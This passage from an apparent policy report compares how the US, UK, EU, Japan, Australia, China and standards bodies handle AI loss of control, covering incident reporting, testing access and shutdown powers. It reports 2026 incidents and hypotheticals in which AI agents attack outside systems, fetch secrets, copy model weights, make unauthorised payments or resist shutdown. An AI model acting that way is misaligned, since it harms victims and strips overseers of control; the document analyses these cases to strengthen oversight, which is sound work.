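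Secrecy can also keep information about a threat from the engineers who need to respond to it. Officials can normally share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their jobs. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an employee at the company with the research agent and plans to use the research agent to copy the model weights. If the only cleared person at the company is a lawyer, the NSA can tell the lawyer, but the lawyer cannot explain to the engineers why they should cancel half the team's passwords that afternoon. The NSA can write an unclassified warning, but it may have to leave out the details that would convince the engineers to act.

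The same problem affects testing. The June order classifies the threshold for a covered model, so a developer may need cleared staff to understand how close its model is to it. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and clearances. He has a point about weapons and espionage, but clearances matter less for catching ordinary mistakes such as the open connection in Irregular's tests.

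To use each agency's strengths, the government could give security clearances to staff in CAISI and at each leading developer before a crisis. The NSA could then explain a threat to someone who knows which of the model's safeguards it affects. Setting this up takes time and money, so it would be hard to do during an incident.

### Bills that would make testing or reporting compulsory

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline, so a shortage of reviewers could lead to models being released before their reviews were finished.

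The bill would give the NSA access and authority it now lacks, but it would not cover loss of control well. Its reviews would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, rather than whether it tends to evade oversight. They would also come too late to help if a model goes wrong during training.

Another House bill responds more directly to the Hugging Face attack. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This power would help if a developer refused to act. But in the 2026 incidents, most of the delay was in noticing the problem, and the bill would not shorten that delay.

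For that reason, compulsory reporting may be the more useful first step. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks and report safety incidents. A separate Republican bill would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. Because the board could not punish anyone, companies might be more frank with it. The board would also partly meet Egan and colleagues' call for a way to learn from each incident.

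The November 2026 elections made AI legislation more likely but did not settle what it will contain. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may act sooner than Congress. They report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

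### What must developers tell California and New York?

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but they must tell a suitable public authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

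The law treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would not have to report the invoice agent's payment of €40,000, and might not have to report even the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt in that attack, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the required sense and whether a hacking test counts as one designed to produce deception.

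California gets some information about models before release. Large developers must regularly send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries are valuable because most of the trouble began during internal use, though each one reflects the developer's own view of its risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Three days is much better than 15 for anyone trying to warn a victim. But the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and Anthropic took at least six months to find the one from January 2026.

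The states have limited power to act on these reports. Their attorneys general can sue a developer that fails to report, and the penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Those sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, though the publicity of a lawsuit may hurt more. Neither state's law lets the office that receives a report enter a data centre or switch off a model. California's emergency office can pass a report to the federal government, which may have relevant intelligence but also has no general power to stop the model.

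Federal law may soon replace these duties. Obernolte's co-author, Lori Trahan, says the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A single national system would be simpler for developers and could send reports to people with the clearances and expertise to understand them. But oversight would be worse than it is now if the state duties ended before a federal office had the staff to read the reports.

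## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments compare?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical specialists and examines many models before release, but it has no legal right to see them. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine their developers, but it has had less time to build a technical staff.

The EU has a law on AI but needs more inspectors to enforce it, while Britain has inspectors but no equivalent law. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, unintentionally illustrated both problems when he discussed factories in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands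 of mills.

### The British institute

AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 advanced models by the time DSIT, then the British science and technology department, reported on the year to spring 2026. It also had access agreements with the major developers.

The institute's budget is large for government AI testing. Transformer puts it at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, which would make it about $90 million (£67 million) a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million but does not specify over what period. That would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, but by less than a fifth if spread over ten.

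AISI's funding seems to pay for useful work. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is decent evidence, though developers choose which findings to publish.

AISI's access to frontier models is less secure than the agreements suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining these models. By 12 October AISI was testing again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the American government. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not compel the American government to allow that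 access.

The AI Security Institute is unusually close to the people who would manage an emergency. It says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending their networks and issued interim guidance on AI agents in August. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* lists much the same measures that security engineers recommend to AI developers, including short-lived credentials, tamper-proof logs and a way to halt agents immediately.

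The NCSC and AISI are also working out how Britain should respond to a serious incident involving agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for, and that responding will require new expertise. AISI has some recent experience, because its own agents attacked outsiders during test runs in July.

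AISI measures the risk of losing control of AI and looks for ways to reduce it. It says it is recruiting for a team on cyber and autonomous systems, and that its research covers safeguards, alignment and control. "Control" here means methods for using a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. AISI is also funding 60 outside research projects through the Alignment Project, and announced the first recipients in February 2026.

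The institute's independence is harder to judge. In July it published an embarrassing account of its own failures, which is a good sign. But several of its leaders used to work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it needs the developers' cooperation. The government has also accepted up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate biosecurity laboratory. There is no evidence that any of this has led the institute to soften its findings, but a tester with a legal right of access would risk less by publishing harsh ones.

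### Would the new British bill give anyone power?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that since 2018 have required Britain's most critical services to defend their computer systems. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would explore using the bill against loss of control, which it described as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

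A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow.

Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives the government. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the bill's scope. Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, describes a much narrower power in *Cyber security*,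 which is to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent.

The two accounts may describe different parts of the same scheme, because much depends on secondary legislation that does not exist yet. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. Until ministers can give one, it makes sense to assume the narrower reading.

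On that reading, the clause would help investigators after an incident but would do little to prevent one. Miller objects that an organisation cannot lose oversight it never had. His company found one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident, and the bill would not require the company to report the near-miss.

In September, members of the House of Lords went further and called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A British shutdown order would be most useful against systems running in Britain, but most of the leading models run elsewhere.

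The House of Commons business and science committee has the more complete proposal. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants such a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release.

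The power to pause training and testing would suit the incidents of 2026 well, because most of them happened before release. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI also has a practical advantage, since a developer may show AISI an unfinished model partly because AISI cannot fine the developer for what it finds. But the separation would work only if the regulator could get AISI's evidence quickly, and developers would soon notice if it did and might then show AISI less.

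### How EU law treats loss of control

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm across the European market. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the leading developers' main models exceed. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

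The Act is vague about how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same words. Stix and colleagues point out that, unlike the Singapore Consensus definition, this one does not imply that the loss is irreversible. That makes the definition easier to enforce, since a regulator does not have to wait for a catastrophe to show that the risk was real.

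For the model behind the research agent, a signatory would go through roughly these steps:

1. Describe how the model could come to act outside human control, for example by copying its weights or tampering with its shutdown script.
2. Test the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is.
3. Compare the result with risk tiers that the company defined in advance, leaving a margin for error.
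4. Add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, and hold back or withdraw the model if they are not enough.
5. Send the AI Office a report that explains the decision, and update it when the model or the evidence changes.

The procedure lets a public official check a company's voluntary safety framework. Its weak point is the third step, where the developer still chooses the tiers. A developer that sets lenient tiers can follow the whole procedure and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office has staff who can explain why the tiers are wrong.

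The Code also sets deadlines for a developer's first report of an incident. Developers have two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, and five days for a serious security breach, which expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. California normally allows 15 days. Both the European and American deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

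Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### What can the AI Office demand?

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It does this through the AI Office, which is one of its departments. The Act gives it four main powers:

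- It can demand documents and other information from a provider.
- It can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- It can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access.

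The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas New York's penalty for a repeat violation reaches $3 million. The European fine is large enough to affect whether a developer releases a model.

The Office sent requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining its powers. These requests can reveal what developers have written about their safeguards, but the Office would have to test the safeguards to find out whether they work, and it would need specialists to do that.

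It is unclear how many people in the EU's AI Office could examine a model for signs that it evades oversight, but the number is probably well below AISI's hundred. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office also promotes AI research and helps apply the rest of the Act. It can hire outside help, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical work on AI safety, including one lot on loss of control. Contractors can help with routine testing, but the Office still needs officials who know what work to request and when to doubt the results.

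The powers also have two gaps that more staff would not close. First, the Act mainly covers products and excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under the Code, signatories should consider risks throughout a model's life, but a company could dispute whether the Office may penalise it for what an unreleased research model did on the company's own computers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

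Second, the procedure is too slow for an emergency. If the research agent enters the systems of a data-labelling company in Lyon, the AI Office can demand the developer's records, test the model and eventually order its withdrawal from the European market. The developer has a right to respond before the Commission fines it. None of these steps is fast enough to stop an attack in progress, and withdrawing the model from sale in Europe would not stop the developer using it internally in California.

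If the labelling company were in Manchester, the NCSC could help it, and AISI could probably explain the agent's behaviour sooner than anyone in Brussels. Neither body could make the developer hand over its logs. Even the new clause might not help if the company were not an essential service or a supplier to one.

### Does regulation cost a country access to AI?

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes how Britain presents itself as an "honest broker" in AI, in contrast to the EU's strict regulation. Part of the reasoning is that a country without its own leading developer must avoid driving foreign ones away. If their newest models arrive late, its defenders have to wait for tools they need to find software flaws before attackers do.

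Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These are real drawbacks, but the comparison only weakly supports the case against regulation. Britain had no law on frontier AI, yet its rate was more than half the EU's, so other causes, such as privacy rules or the order in which companies launch products, must explain much of the delay. Based on these figures, the EU's additional rules appear to have affected at most about one release in 25. After only a few months of enforcement, nobody can know whether the rules prevent enough harm to justify that effect.

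### Japan, Australia and China

Japan has produced detailed guidance but has no regulator to enforce it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assumes that incidents are inevitable and sorts systems into four categories according to whether they are observable and whether they are controllable. For example, if staff can see the research agent misusing a password but cannot cancel the password, the system is observable but uncontrollable.

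The guide describes itself as a conceptual framework and a reference, and leaves readers to decide what to do with its contents. Careful companies could learn a good deal from it, but others can ignore it. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines.

In September 2025, nobody in the Australian government was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that the country did have suitable regulators for AI in aeroplanes and medical devices. Australia's critical infrastructure law covered AI infrastructure only if it served the government or other critical infrastructure.

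ASPI's report surveyed 64 experts about five national threats from AI. They estimated a 10–20% chance that a loss of control would cause at least "moderate" harm in the next five years, though this is opinion rather than a measured rate. "Moderate" harm starts at ten deaths or an economic cost above $20 million. An event costing that much would be only a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of the experts considered the government's measures inadequate.

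The article called for an Australian institute to test models, and two months later the government announced one. Such an institute helps with expertise, but it would not by itself have shortened the 84 days Australia waited to hear about the incident at its Medicare portal. Shortening the wait would have required a duty on foreign developers to report, or a better alarm at the portal.

China has strong regulatory powers and has issued guidance on loss of control. In September 2025, its national cybersecurity standards committee and its computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's principles, but the framework is not binding.

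China's Cyberspace Administration has binding powers. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and the regulator can order a service to suspend operations. These checks focus on what a service produces, especially politically forbidden content. They give the state a means of overseeing AI companies, but a model that produces no forbidden content could still evade its operators' control. Outsiders also have little way to tell how the regulator would use its powers in a loss-of-control incident.

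Much of China's expertise is in universities and state-backed laboratories. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings several of them together and represents them abroad. Some of its research resembles AISI's, but it is a coalition of institutions and has no regulatory powers.

### The network of institutes

Government testing bodies also cooperate through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

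Members have run joint tests, including one on AI agents, to find out why the same model can get different results in different laboratories. A finding is more credible when several governments can reproduce it. The tests also help smaller countries learn methods that they could not afford to develop.

The network cannot compel developers to act, and sharing methods does not guarantee access to models. The American block on foreign testers affected all the other members at once, because most of the models they want to examine come from the United States. China, the other main source, is not a member, so the network has no channel of its own for testing an unreleased Chinese model or for warning the Chinese authorities about an agent that has crossed the border.

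### The five tests applied to each jurisdiction

The staff numbers, sums of money and descriptions of legal powers in the table come from official documents and laws. The ratings, such as "strong" or "weak", and the comments on independence are judgements.

| Jurisdiction | Access | Expertise | Resources | Authority over developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By agreement, which the US government interrupted in 2026 | Strong, with over 100 technical staff at AISI | Strong, with an additional £120 million for AISI | Weak, since AISI has no statutory powers and the cyber bill's effect is uncertain | Fair, because AISI publishes unwelcome findings but needs developers' consent |
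| European Union | Can demand documents and access to models on the EU market | Developing | Moderate, with over 125 staff in 2025 for all the AI Office's work | Strong for products, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, but doubtful for internal research | Fairly good, because the Office does not need developers' consent, though it faces political pressure |
| Japan | Mostly by agreement | Fair, with detailed incident guidance | Modest | Weak, because the guidance is voluntary and the 2025 law has no fines | Fair |
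| Australia | Little in 2025 | Developing, with an institute announced in November 2025 | Modest | Weak for general-purpose AI | Too early to judge |
| China | Strong for services offered to the public | Strong, but spread across many institutions | Probably large, though hard to measure from outside | Strong, including power to suspend services | Weak, because regulators answer to the party leadership and publish little |

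## What can standards bodies do?

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both leave much of the technical detail to standards, documents that describe an agreed way of doing or testing something. A good standard gives regulators, customers and courts a common description of adequate work. Standards bodies cannot inspect a developer's systems or order anyone to follow their documents. Most of the documents relevant to AI agents that act outside their instructions are unfinished or deal mainly with a different danger.

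### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. It works on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) through a joint committee called SC 42. ISO takes each international standard through six stages:

1. Proposal: the committee's participating countries vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority must approve, and at least five countries must actively support the work and nominate experts.
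2. Preparation: a working group of experts writes drafts until its members agree. They act as individuals, not as national delegates.
3. Committee: the participating countries comment on successive drafts until they reach consensus on the technical content.
4. Enquiry: all national members can comment and vote for three months.
5. Approval: all national members have two months for a final yes or no vote.
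6. Publication.

A draft passes each of its last two votes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, eight can block a standard that the other 22 want, because eight is more than a quarter of 30. This gives drafters a reason to leave out anything controversial.

The experts' employers usually pay for their time. IPPC's *Outline of ISO process for developing standards* (2011), a paper for a plant-health treaty body, explains that ISO checks at the proposal stage whether companies and other interested parties will commit the resources. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, one day a week for three years costs $240,000. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a university department or a group representing victims might not be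 able to.

An ISO standard can take up to 36 months on the default track, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. The shortest route, which goes straight from proposal to enquiry, can take as little as nine months. AI models change much faster. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI agents, AI capabilities shift significantly every few months. The table assumes a new leading model every four months.

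| Document | Period measured | Length | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standard, default track | Proposal to publication | Up to 36 months | 9 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controlling AI systems | First recorded stage to publication | 32 months | 8 |
| NIST's incident response guide, third revision | First public draft to final version | 12 months | 3 |
| ISO standard, shortest track | Proposal to publication | 9 months | 2 |
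| The American practices of October 2026 | Workshop to publication | 5 months | 1 |

The two American periods leave out earlier work, so they make NIST look somewhat faster than it was. The dates for its guide come from NIST's *Incident Response* page. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* says that standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, and that AI standards will probably need more frequent updates.

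A slow process harms some standards less than others. A rule that an agent must not be able to alter its own logs could last for many generations of models, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities might be out of date before the final vote. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points to the early internet, where the TCP/IP protocols, which their engineers tested and revised openly, overtook the more formal OSI standards. If formal bodies cannot shorten their process for AI, the formats that large companies already use will keep becoming standards by default.

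### What the formal bodies have produced

The formal document that comes closest to addressing loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Work on it began in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and ended in April 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024* (2024). It covers how people observe a system's state and take control from it, what resources the transfer uses, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate all of this. Its published scope does not mention systems that hide their actions or keep running after a shutdown order.

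SC 42 is also writing a standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on what AI systems should log. It clarified the project's scope at its Versailles meeting (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). At the same meeting, it supported a nine-month extension for a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, despite a British objection. The extension moved the taxonomy's proposed publication date to April 2027. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) for generative AI. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries attended the meeting to discuss it.

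In 2021, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose job includes writing standards that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was at the public enquiry stage in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). The draft concerns the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants, and has little direct bearing on an unreleased research agent.

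ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in 2025. These requirements mainly protect the AI system from attackers, but as with RAND's security levels, some of the measures would also restrict a misbehaving agent.

### A written procedure or a working off switch

Assessors use a management standard to check whether a process exists and a technical standard to check whether a safeguard works. Organisations can be certified under the best-known AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, by showing that they have suitable policies, responsibilities and reviews.

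TS 8200 shows the difference because it raises both questions. Its statement of purpose, reproduced by AI Standards Hub, calls on designers to identify the points where someone may need to take control. For the research agent, an assessor could check this by reading the developer's shutdown procedure and confirming that someone is responsible for it.

The same statement calls for control to be transferable "within reasonable time" and for the transfer to be tested. An assessor could start 1,000 of the research agent's jobs, cancel their permission to run and count how many are still producing output a minute later. If the standard allows none and three are still producing output, the developer fails, however good its written procedure is.

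But "reasonable time" has no set length, so two assessors could run this test and disagree about the result. OpenAI's Control Room can take 35 seconds to stop a job, which would pass a one-minute limit but fail a ten-second one. Before choosing between those limits, somebody has to find out how much damage an agent can do in the extra 50 seconds.

### NIST's guidance and Task Group 8

NIST can respond faster than ISO because it can publish guidance without a vote of national bodies. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a distinction between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. NIST's planned update of SP 800-61, its general incident response guide, reflects this distinction.

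The part on misuse and malfunction would be more relevant to loss of control, but MeriTalk reports it only as a possibility. The October practices provide some of the missing guidance for training and testing, and the part on misuse and malfunction could extend that guidance to agents in everyday use, such as the one that reconciles invoices.

NIST may also revise its guides to managing logs (SP 800-92) and sharing information about threats (SP 800-150). According to ExecutiveGov, NIST plans a community of interest that would use exercises and real incidents to find further gaps.

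Task Group 8, part of NIST's AI consortium, deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. It is for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents on long tasks. Members commented on the October practices. However, NIST's later report on the workshop lists convening the group as a plan, so the group is probably at an early stage. It could quickly add developers' practical knowledge to public guidance. It also gives the companies that would follow the guidance an early chance to shape it.

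Other NIST projects apply existing security guidance to AI. One adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls. Another, the Cyber AI Profile, adapts its Cybersecurity Framework and was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder). Workshop participants were concerned about whether the profile would stay stable over time and wanted consistent terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*).

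NIST has also lost some of the people who do this work. Its March 2026 report on monitoring AI after release has eight authors, and four had left the institute by the time it came out.

### Security communities

Security practitioners maintain shared lists of weaknesses and attacks, which they can revise without an international vote. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It traces the problem to giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A later OWASP list for agents includes "rogue agents".

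MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS assumes an attacker, so it doesn't quite fit an agent that acts without anyone directing it. It could still be a useful starting point for the catalogue of agent attacks that Gekker and colleagues want, because a stolen password gives an agent the same access as it gives a person.

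In October 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, which adapts NIST's general incident response guide and includes a chart of who does what. For taking a model offline, the chart makes the engineers responsible for the work and the incident commander accountable for the outcome, with lawyers consulted and the communications team kept informed. A company could adopt this chart in an afternoon, and doing so might prevent an argument during an incident.

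The framework's six sample playbooks all deal with attacks, including poisoned training data and hidden instructions. None covers an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's involvement. This gap matters for recovery because the framework suggests using material from incidents in later training. That may help a model resist a known attack, but an agent that broke its limits without being attacked could learn to avoid detection. The October practices' advice on training-safe recovery responds to this danger.

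### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and other large developers have since joined. The Forum runs an information-sharing arrangement for its members. Its slides for the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds of information it covers:

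- Vulnerabilities and weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

A control incident has no category of its own, though it might count as a vulnerability or as evidence of a worrying capability. A separate category would be useful. For example, several competing developers used tests from the contractor Irregular, and if any of them had warned early that a supposedly offline machine could reach the internet, the others might have checked their own machines.

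The Forum takes no part in compulsory incident reporting. In its slides, it advises governments against reporting deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis, and against rules that accidentally make voluntary sharing a reportable event. Both recommendations are sensible if the aim is candour between companies. But a victim needs to know quickly that somebody has stolen its passwords. A short first notice, followed by a fuller report, would meet both needs.

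*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers first agree among themselves through the Forum, and that formal bodies then bring in other interested parties and refine the result. This would probably save time, but outsiders would join after the developers had chosen the terms and the starting point.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that a standard becomes binding if lawmakers refer to it in regulation. The EU does this through harmonised standards, and authorities presume that a company following one meets the corresponding legal requirement. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU Code of Practice fills this role for now. California takes a lighter approach and requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards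 into their safety frameworks.

Government purchasing can have a similar effect without a new law. An agency can refuse to buy an AI agent unless the contract gives it audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and access to evidence, all of which participants in NIST's workshop wanted. This works best for products, because a contract to supply the government with a chatbot may not cover the developer's unreleased research agent, even if that agent breaks into a hospital's computers.

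Insurers can reward compliance with lower premiums. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost its insurer $50 million, for an expected cost of $1 million a year. If a containment standard halves that chance, the insurer can reduce the premium by up to $500,000 without losing money on average. If the developer meets the standard only on paper, the insurer collects less but its expected cost stays the same. It therefore has a financial reason to check that the standard works.

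*Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise argues that a standard has to reduce harm to be credible, and that evidence of compliance should be good enough to reveal poor work and attempts to game the standard. Insurers still have few past incidents from which to estimate the 2%, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes of a loss of control.

Courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and the National Law Review expects them to use the October practices this way. But following common practice is not a complete defence in American law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An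 AI developer could similarly meet a weak standard and still lose a lawsuit.

### Is it too early to standardise?

The case for waiting is strongest where a standard would have to specify how to detect deception or measure the risk of losing control. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring AI after release were still at an early stage. It lists identifying deceptive behaviour among the unsolved problems. Federal agencies already have requirements for continuous monitoring, even though there is no settled method for doing it.

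Older industries are further ahead than AI in safety standards and regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI with carmaking, which has the safety standard ISO 26262, and with offshore energy, where British regulations have required safety cases since 1992. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends building on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. That definition is hard to apply to loss of control, because nobody can yet give a well-supported estimate of its probability.

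Some standards, such as shared terms, do not need that number and can come first. NIST's consortium has published a simple way to classify an agent's access to tools by whether the agent can only read, write within limits or write freely, and by whether it works in a trusted environment. An agent that only reads documents on a company's own system is at one end of the range, and an agent that operates a computer on the open internet is at the other. Companies can use this classification to compare what their agents could reach, but not to predict whether an agent will misbehave.

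Standards bodies can then write test methods and minimum baselines. For example, they could require testers to confirm that a machine meant to be offline is offline before running a hacking test on it. That rule doesn't depend on a theory of machine motives. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for high-quality red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, ahead of incident response playbooks. Irregular sells this kind of testing and could gain from such a standard. That is a reason to let others help write it, but the network check would still be worth requiring.

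### Who writes the rules, and who games them?

*Position* (2026) argues for ISO-like protocols for AI but acknowledges critics' fear that standards protect established companies from new competitors. In European AI standardisation, the vast majority of participants represented industry, according to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that citizens and small companies could lose further influence when JTC 21 adopts texts from ISO and IEC, because those bodies have members worldwide. Standards bodies also rely on selling their documents. ISO (2024) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page TS 8200, which could deter a volunteer who wants to check what the experts agreed.

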